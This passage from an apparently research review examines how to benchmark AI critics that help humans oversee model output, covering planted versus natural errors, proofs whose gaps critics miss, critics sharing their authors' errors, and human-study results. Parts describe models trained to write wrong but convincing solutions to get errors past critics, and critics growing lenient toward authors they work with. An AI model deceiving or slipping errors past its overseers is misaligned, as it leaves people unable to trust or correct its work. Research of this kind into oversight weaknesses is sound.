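| Form | Mostly false statements | Also missing arguments and misread questions |
| Seriousness | Usually enough to spoil the answer | Anything from a typo to a fatal gap |
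| Visibility | An expert could find and label the error | People may overlook the error |
| Intent | Accidental | Possibly meant to mislead |

### Planted and natural errors

McAleese and colleagues compared planted and natural errors in 2024. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code, mostly in Python. For the "inserted bugs", contractors added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and checked that a critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this check. The "detected bugs" were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from answers that a human rater had marked down for a clear fault.

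| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| How often raters preferred a model's critique to a person's | Over 80% | 63% |

The model's advantage over human reviewers was much smaller on natural bugs than on inserted ones. Some of that difference comes from how the team chose the bugs. A person had already caught every natural bug, which favours human reviewers, while contractors had deliberately made the inserted bugs subtle.

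Training on inserted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. It was better than ordinary ChatGPT at catching inserted bugs, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on detected bugs. The team attributes the less comprehensive critiques partly to the critic being more cautious and partly to less training compute, so the mix of bugs may not be the whole explanation.

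A planted bug might also be detectable from superficial signs, such as an edited line that doesn't match the style of the rest. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code and found that small models struggled, so the edits probably left no obvious signs.

Neither set contains natural errors that people miss, which are the errors an overseer most needs help finding. The team looked for such errors by sampling many ChatGPT solutions to difficult competition programming problems and pairing one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly, and the team reports that the critics couldn't spot the bugs.

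### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a broader collection of errors with expert annotations, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language based on formal logic. Recchia and colleagues argue that much of the earlier oversight research used school mathematics and similar tasks, which are unrepresentative of the difficult problems people will need help with.

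The critic judges whether a solution is correct and describes any error. A Claude model then checks whether the description matches the expert's. The table shows, for each dataset, the share of flaws that the best model described correctly. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

| Dataset | Source of the flawed text | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
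| Medical exam questions | Models' own mistakes | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate science questions | Experts wrote the flawed solutions | 69% | 79% (o3 with extra information) |
| University-level theorem questions | Language models wrote the flawed solutions | 87% | 91% (o3 with extra information) |
| Surgery questions | Language models wrote the solutions | 82% | 85% (three clinicians) |
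| Arguments about whether a program is correct | Language models wrote the arguments | 77% | 60% (experts) |
| Arguments that judge the program correctly for faulty reasons | Language models wrote the arguments | 40% | 26% (experts) |

For the science and theorem questions, the comparison score comes from o3 rather than a human. The team showed o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. On the science questions, its description matched the expert's only 79% of the time, so some of the remaining misses by ordinary critics may reflect ambiguous labels.

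The last row is the closest to a problem an overseer would face with critics. A reviewer correctly says that a program is wrong but gives a mistaken explanation. The best model found the fault in 40% of these arguments. The team read common failures and found that both models and human annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion. But the experts' low score also suggests that they disagreed about what the fault was.

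This collection does not show whether planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. The best model did better on the models' own medical mistakes than on flaws that experts wrote into science solutions, but these two sets of errors differ in subject as well as source. Separating the two effects would require planted and natural errors in solutions to the same questions. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introducing flaws is somewhat artificial and that the flaws they used may differ from the errors of deceptive models.

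### Gaps in research proofs

Natural errors in research can look quite different from a false step in an exam answer. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions are unpublished. In its second batch, four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and at least two experts refereed each solution. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that the solutions tended to treat routine parts in great detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Some claimed that a key result followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain it.

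When an argument leaves a claim unproved, every sentence near the gap may still be true. To catch the gap, a critic has to notice that the claim needs a proof and, if the claim cites a paper, check what that paper proves. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, the olympiad benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, count missing justifications as errors, but their exam and competition problems rarely require a critic to check the research literature.

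In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and a separate copy of the same model criticises it over many rounds. The system reports a problem as solved only if a fresh copy, which has not seen the earlier drafts, also accepts the proof. ProofCouncil produced solutions to nine of these ten problems, and the referees judged six of the solutions correct with at most minor revisions, the best result of the four systems.

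On problem 8, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof depended on a technical claim that neither it nor its references established. Schmitt and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5-Pro to assess the proof again. It partly identified the critical passage as the weak point, but rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions after it was given the human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved after it was also given the referees' reports. A benchmark that scored only whether a critic located the error might have given the first reassessment credit, even though it badly underestimated how serious the error was.

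On problem 3, the critic made the opposite mistake: it rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees judged the final version correct up to minor revisions. The critic may have found real but minor faults and applied too strict a standard. A benchmark that labels every solution "correct" or "incorrect" can't distinguish an overly strict critic from one that invents errors.

In Problem 10, a critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted the proof in seven rounds, but a fresh critic rejected it each time. The referees agreed with the fresh critic, since they thought the solution needed major revisions. The benchmarks described so far give a critic each solution without this history, so they would not detect a critic that becomes more lenient as it works with an author.

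These individual cases don't show how often critics fail. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil later did better, passing nine of ten problems in First Proof's third batch in October 2026, while GPT-6 Astra passed seven. But the problems and scoring had changed, so this doesn't show that its critic had improved. Incorrect solutions could now receive negative scores while blank ones received zero, so accepting an incorrect proof could result in a lower score than withholding it.

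### Errors spread over a long piece of work

McAleese and colleagues used short code and did not study bugs spread over many lines. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable error in a proof for an olympiad problem. An early lemma states that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. A critic can find this error only by comparing the two lemmas.

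One study compared having a language model read a whole proof with a method that rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and has a model check each block separately. On Hard2Verify, a set of competition proofs, both approaches found about 90% of the faulty steps. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected, the block method found significantly more errors than direct reading. It also made fewer false accusations on both sets. Testing only on competition proofs would have missed the block method's advantage in finding errors.

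The research papers make a more realistic test, but here too the benchmark labels only errors that somebody eventually noticed. If a critic finds an error that nobody has reported, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, so Barkallah and colleagues treat their false-alarm figures for these papers as upper limits.

### Errors the critic shares with the author

Schmitt and colleagues also tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers and received expert feedback on 21 of the results. No expert reported a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. But in two cases, the system had misread the problem and solved an easier version. The critic reads the problem the same way as the author, so Schmitt and colleagues think it is unlikely to catch such mistakes.

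A study using medical images gives stronger evidence of shared errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models.

Some models accept almost any answer, and some write more convincing wrong answers than others. After adjusting for both, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. If a model accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, those odds ratios would mean it accepted about 78% to 93% of its own.

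Re-solving catches few of these errors. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79% of cases. The imaginary re-solver from earlier objected to all 50 wrong answers because it never repeated another author's mistake. If the 50 wrong answers were its own and it repeated its mistakes 79% of the time, it would object to only about 10.

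A benchmark built from other models' solutions misses this weakness, so a re-solver could score very well on it and then be used to check its own work. The errors can also survive repeated correction. When Jin and colleagues used the models' verdicts as feedback for five rounds of self-correction, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end and had been accepted, and the models corrected no more than 6%.

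These rates may not apply to large models or to text. Jin and colleagues found that models accepted wrong answers much more often on medical images than on general ones. But DeepSeek-R1's lower score on its own reasoning, mentioned earlier, suggests the problem isn't limited to images.

Benchmark designers could test for shared errors by having every critic answer the questions first. If there is an answer key, they can easily use it to find the wrong answers. Testing each critic only on its own mistakes would be unfair, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and they may be harder to spot. Jin and colleagues avoided this by having every critic judge the mistakes of every model that wrote answers.

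### Errors meant to mislead

An average catch rate is less useful when the author is trying to get errors past the critic. Against the critic in the opening example, a misleading author would leave out cases rather than make calculation slips, so the catch rate would fall from 87.5% to 20%. The overseer then needs to know the critic's lowest catch rate across all the errors the author could use.

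The bugs inserted for McAleese and colleagues' study partly imitate this, because contractors looked for bugs that a critic sometimes missed. But people wrote them, and a model might hide errors differently. Another approach is to train a model to deceive, as in a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, in which a "sneaky" model learned to write wrong but convincing solutions to school mathematics problems. A critic that had only seen accidental errors might do much worse against such a model, and a benchmark of accidental errors would not reveal this.

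### When most of the work is sound

Even if the errors in a benchmark are realistic, there may be too many of them. Many benchmarks contain about as many flawed answers as sound ones. Suppose a critic flags 90% of flawed items (90% sensitivity) and passes 90% of sound ones (90% specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 items.

| | Half the items are flawed | 2% of the items are flawed |
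|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged | 450 of 500 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound items flagged | 50 of 500 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 450 / 500 = 90% | 18 / 116 = about 16% |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but in the second, about five out of six flags are false alarms. For 90% of its flags to be correct when only 2% of items are flawed, it would need a specificity of about 99.8%. A benchmark with 100 sound items is too small to show whether a critic meets that standard, because a critic with a false-alarm rate of a few percent could still flag none of them.

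The critic is still useful at the lower rate. An overseer who checked the 116 flagged items would see 18 of the 20 errors, while one who picked items at random would have to check about 900 to see as many. But the overseer would also have to recognise that the other 98 flagged items were false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues found a similar pattern in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of such answers. CriticGPT was therefore much better than chance at finding bad answers, though about three quarters of its flags didn't substantially lower the rating.

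The right proportion of flawed items depends on the work. The First Proof referees rejected or asked for major revisions to three of ProofCouncil's nine solutions, so the proportion in a balanced benchmark is fairly close for very hard mathematics. It would be much too high for routine work that is nearly always right. Designers can report sensitivity and specificity separately so that readers can repeat the calculation with the error rate in their own work.

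Longer work also makes false alarms more likely. If a critic wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a sound argument of 100 steps. For a sound argument of ten steps, the chance is just under 10%.

### The case for simple, labelled errors

Simple errors are still useful because designers know exactly what is wrong with each item, so they can give every critic the same errors and compare the results. Natural errors are harder to label, and they are expensive to collect when most of the work is sound. If 2% of items had errors, experts would have to check about 5,000 items to find 100 flawed ones.

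McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. In automated grading by GPT-4, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted bugs and detected natural ones. Training on inserted bugs therefore helped with some natural bugs too.

A controlled comparison can support a claim such as "critic A catches more planted bugs of this type than critic B". It can also expose a weak critic, because one that misses simple examples of an error is unlikely to catch subtle ones. But the comparison doesn't show how many errors either critic would catch in real work, and it may not predict which would catch more. The two ways of checking proofs found similar shares of errors in competition solutions but not in research papers. CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs did not always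 extend to detected bugs.

Designers could make simple tests more useful by reporting a catch rate for each type of error. Someone who knows roughly how common each type is in their own work could then recalculate the score, as in the opening example. This assumes that a critic catches planted and natural errors of the same type equally often, which designers would need to check on at least a sample of natural errors.

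## Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness to human overseers

Realistic errors and reliable labels make a benchmark a better test of the critic, but they don't show how people will respond to its critiques. A reader may ignore a true objection or believe a false one. A benchmark has criterion validity only if critics that score higher on it also improve people's judgement more.

### Help and harm

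The natural measure of help is the change in the overseer's accuracy:

help = accuracy with the critique − accuracy without it

A critique can correct a wrong judgement, but it can also talk someone out of a right one, so the same quantity is

help = (judgements corrected − judgements spoiled) / all judgements

Critiques that are wrong but convincing lead human overseers to make worse judgements. A benchmark that tests only the critic can show how many critiques are wrong, but not how many of those people would believe.

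Suppose an overseer judges 100 answers and gets 60 right without help. To keep the sums simple, the 60% applies equally to answers the critic judges correctly and answers it misjudges. Compare three imaginary critics:

- The bare critic gives the right verdict 90% of the time but, like the bare critique of the coin problem, offers only its own final answer. The overseer gives way in one out of three disagreements.
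- The checkable critic gives the right verdict 80% of the time. It names the faulty step and the fault, or lists the checks that the answer passed. In a disagreement, the overseer gives way three times out of four if the critic is right and one time out of four if it is wrong.
- The persuasive critic is also right 80% of the time, but its false critiques sound as good as its true ones. The overseer gives way three times out of four in either case.

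The bare critic is right about 90 answers, and the overseer alone would have misjudged 36 of those. The overseer gives way to the critic on a third of the 36, which corrects 12. Of the 10 answers the critic misjudges, the overseer alone would have judged 6 correctly but now misjudges 2 of them.

| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Judgements corrected | Judgements spoiled | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
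| Bare | 90% | 12 | 2 | 70% |
| Checkable | 80% | 24 | 3 | 81% |
| Persuasive | 80% | 24 | 9 | 75% |

A verdict benchmark would put the bare critic first and the other two level, yet the bare critic helps least.

A good reply to this example is that the overseer would have reached 90% by adopting all of the bare critic's verdicts. That policy is right for an overseer who has solid evidence that the critic is 90% accurate on this kind of work. Overseers often lack such evidence, because nobody has an answer key for the work they are reviewing. An overseer who adopts every verdict also can't catch any of the critic's mistakes.

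A persuasive critic helps an overseer only if it is accurate enough. If the persuasive critic were right half the time, it would correct 15 of every 100 judgements but spoil 22.5, lowering the overseer's accuracy from 60% to 52.5%. If the overseer accepts true and false critiques equally often, the critic must be right more than 60% of the time, the overseer's own accuracy, to improve the overseer's judgements.

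### A study that could test prediction

Testing whether scores predict help requires an experiment along these lines:

1. Choose at least twenty critics with widely varying scores on the benchmark.
2. Have every critic criticise the same answers. Experts know which answers are right, but the overseers do not, and none of the answers come from the benchmark.
3. For each answer an overseer judges, pick at random which critic's critique to show, or show none.
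4. Calculate the help each critic gave.
5. Correlate help with benchmark scores across critics.

Random assignment is needed because people who could choose when to ask for a critique would probably ask about the hardest answers. An unassisted group is needed to tell whether the critiques help. Subtracting its accuracy from every critic's result doesn't change the correlation with benchmark scores, but without that group, a strong correlation could mean only that high-scoring critics reduced people's accuracy less than low-scoring ones did.

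*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) plans a randomised pilot in which 50 students will each commit to an independent review of a manuscript, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. Recording the first judgement lets researchers count directly how many judgements change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. It may also make people more sceptical of the feedback, so the results might not apply to overseers who see the critique straight away. The pilot will show whether feedback helps, but not whether a benchmark score predicts how much it helps.

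When testing whether benchmark scores predict usefulness to overseers, the sample size is the number of critics. With two critics, the correlation is always +1 or −1 unless they tie on either measure. With three, the standard formula for a confidence interval fails because it divides by the square root of the number of critics minus three, which is zero. The table shows the intervals for an observed correlation of 0.6.

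| Number of critics | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Recruiting more overseers makes the estimate for each critic more precise, but it doesn't narrow these intervals much if there are only a few critics.

The critics' scores also have to vary enough. If r is the correlation across a wide range of critics, and a narrower group has scores only u times as spread out, the correlation within that group is about

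r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.7 across all critics falls to about 0.24 among leading models whose scores are a quarter as spread out (u = 0.25). A researcher who tested only those models might wrongly conclude that the benchmark predicts nothing, although it would be of little use to a developer choosing between them. A good study would therefore report both correlations.

Existing critics span a suitable range of scores. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had language models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which a fair score would also need to include.

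Collecting enough human judgements is also feasible. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Splitting these equally between twenty critics and an unassisted group would give about 1,700 judgements each. The standard error for an accuracy of 65% would be about 1.2 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person judges many items.

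### Experiments with people

The experiments that follow show what assistance did for people, but none of them had enough critics to test prediction.

Saunders and colleagues used only their best model to assist labelers. Its critiques raised the share of model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The results with planted flaws, described earlier, show that critiques helped labelers catch more real problems and didn't just make them fussier. Labelers also reported more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier test, they reported 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

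People who find more flaws do not necessarily judge answers better. In a less well-known experiment, the team first tried to measure judgement by having people compare answers, treating the combined view of five unassisted people as the truth. Human-written critiques significantly improved accuracy, but model-written critiques produced only small gains, within the noise. The team abandoned the task because it needed so much labelling.

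The paper contains something like a benchmark score, which is how often people rated critiques from various sources as helpful. They rated human critiques helpful more often than the model's, which fits the comparison result. But that covers only two sources of critiques, and one of them was human.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors code to review with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. The contractors mostly kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unassisted people, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than unassisted reviews. Other contractors rated the reviews, so the experiment measured the quality of written reviews, not the accuracy of final decisions.

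"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" reports how often ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught known bugs. Two critics are too few to establish a correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness, but another experiment in the paper shows why a bug-catching score might fail to predict how much a critic helps. The team could make CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter without retraining it, and longer critiques included both more real bugs and more invented ones. A benchmark that counted only caught bugs would favour the longest setting, but McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would help annotators most. To find out, they would have had to collect separate training data for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

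They also describe an ideal test, more demanding than measuring the overseer's accuracy, that would train models on judgements made with and without critiques and compare the resulting models. Instead of running it, they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent biases. Such biases could matter a great deal, because a model in training can learn to exploit a consistent bias more easily than random mistakes.

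The strongest evidence that a model's score doesn't determine its usefulness comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, which used one fact-checking assistant and varied only what people saw of its work. Separate groups, averaging about 72 people, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, fewer than people did on their own.

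| What people saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% accurate | 61.5% accurate |
| Search results and quoted evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than unassisted |

The full output helped most when the assistant was right and did harm when the assistant was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Evidence alone was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly improved accuracy overall. A benchmark that scores verdicts could not have scored it, because it contained no verdict.

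How much the assistant helped also changed with the overseers, though its benchmark score would have stayed the same. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score made them significantly less accurate than no help.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also found that people benefited from material they could check. It tested an assistant that cites documents for people reviewing requests to rule against defendants who had not responded. Across 204 cases, reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked faster. Because the study tested only one assistant, it cannot show whether benchmark scores predict usefulness.

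Surveys can't replace these experiments. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI conference. Survey respondents praised the reviews for being thorough and catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but complained about length, nitpicking and misreadings. The organisers separately tested the AI on synthetic errors. A system could do well on both the survey and the error test without making anyone's decisions more accurate.

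### When people believe a wrong answer

Shi and colleagues measured harm on a larger scale. Their tasks included spotting deception, judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and checking facts. In one form of help, people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in most of them for the person to review. Both gave people a model's opinion with supporting text, though neither is a critique in the narrow sense. The human figures below use the most common answer among three people.

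| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People's accuracy, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| The same, where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Sonnet barely changed overall accuracy, but people lost 16.1 points on the questions it got wrong. The parts add up as follows:

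change = 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

The weights, 0.653 and 0.347, come from the model's accuracy, but the 7.3 and the 16.1 depend on how people responded to right and wrong advice. The 16.1 is more worrying for oversight, because the overseer is there to catch the model's mistakes. On unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

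People did worse with the more accurate model, the opposite of what we would expect if benchmark scores predicted usefulness. But this comparison is weak evidence, because each model provided a different kind of help and Shi and colleagues don't claim that the assistance caused the differences. On two of the datasets, the models could also search the web when the team measured their accuracy, but the assistants could not. On one of those, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's candidates. A study of whether scores predict usefulness would have to benchmark the same system that people use.

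Showing alternatives did little to protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of the other two was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% on a set of emotional conversations, although the answers appeared in random order.

A shared critique can also make different overseers' mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to support a conclusion, and the closer agreement could be an improvement. But if people agree because they followed the critique, a panel loses much of its value. A majority vote of three independent people who are each right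 70% of the time is right 78.4% of the time, but voting adds nothing if all three follow the same critique. Where panels make the decision, an experiment on critics should therefore measure the accuracy of panels as well as individuals.

People can also spot a mistake without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%). Counting the errors people notice would therefore give a different result from measuring their final decisions.

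### Verifier gain

Human experiments are expensive, so researchers often measure how much a critic helps a program instead. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied a simple version. One model, the solver, keeps answering a question until another, the verifier, calls an answer correct. Their measure is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all the solver's answers that are correct

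A critic can have high verdict accuracy but no gain, where gain is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. Suppose 80 of a solver's 100 answers are correct. A critic that accepts every answer has a verdict accuracy of 80% and a gain of zero. A stricter critic that accepts 56 of the 80 correct answers and 1 of the 20 wrong ones has a lower verdict accuracy of (56 + 19) / 100 = 75%. But 56 of the 57 answers it accepts are correct, so its gain is 98.2% − 80% = 18.2 points.

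Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine question sets covering mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. They checked verifier gain on 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with higher verifier gain improved more in practice, and verifier gain tracked improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

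Verdict accuracy alone did not reliably predict gain. Among the 21 models trained to follow instructions, better solvers generally gave more accurate verdicts. But they were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and they gained no more from checking their own work. Gains were greatest when the solver and verifier came from different model families.

To find out why, the team converted each model's solutions into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and measured how similar the lists were for each pair of models. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. For pairs from different families, gain also fell significantly as similarity rose. A critic's usefulness therefore depends partly on whose work it checks, which a single benchmark score doesn't capture.

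The gains from self-checking were probably also small because some models had already checked their work while solving, so they had less to gain from checking it again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Verifier gain is a better guide than verdict accuracy for automatic filtering, but it is only a proxy for usefulness to people. The filtering program acts on every verdict and doesn't use the explanation, so the checkable and persuasive critics from the earlier example could have identical gains. The program can also request another answer whenever the verifier rejects one. A verifier that approved only 1% of correct answers and no wrong ones would have the highest possible gain, but an overseer judging a particular answer would learn almost nothing from its rejection.

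### A model in the overseer's place

A closer substitute is a language model that reads the critique and makes its own decision. Elasky and colleagues used this design, and of the studies covered here, theirs comes closest to testing whether scores predict usefulness. For each of five critic-judge pairings, they compared how well the critic and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. In three pairings, the critic was clearly better, and adding its arguments raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over reading only what the answer's author wrote. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good, and adding the critic made no significant difference.

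Here, the critic's verdict score predicted how much it helped the judge, provided it was compared with the judge's own score. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. If human overseers behaved the same way, the help they received would be roughly the critic's score minus their own, and a verdict benchmark would be a reasonable guide to it.

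Five pairings is a small sample, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A measure unrelated to help would still have ranked the two failures lowest one time in ten by chance. Another plausible measure, how much better a model was at checking answers than at producing them, was positive in all five pairings, so it didn't separate the successes from the failures. The critics' scores also came from the same tasks the judges worked on, whereas a benchmark has to predict help on different tasks.

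The rule also fails in at least one experiment with people. The fact-checking assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity* was less accurate than the people it helped, so the rule would have predicted no benefit.
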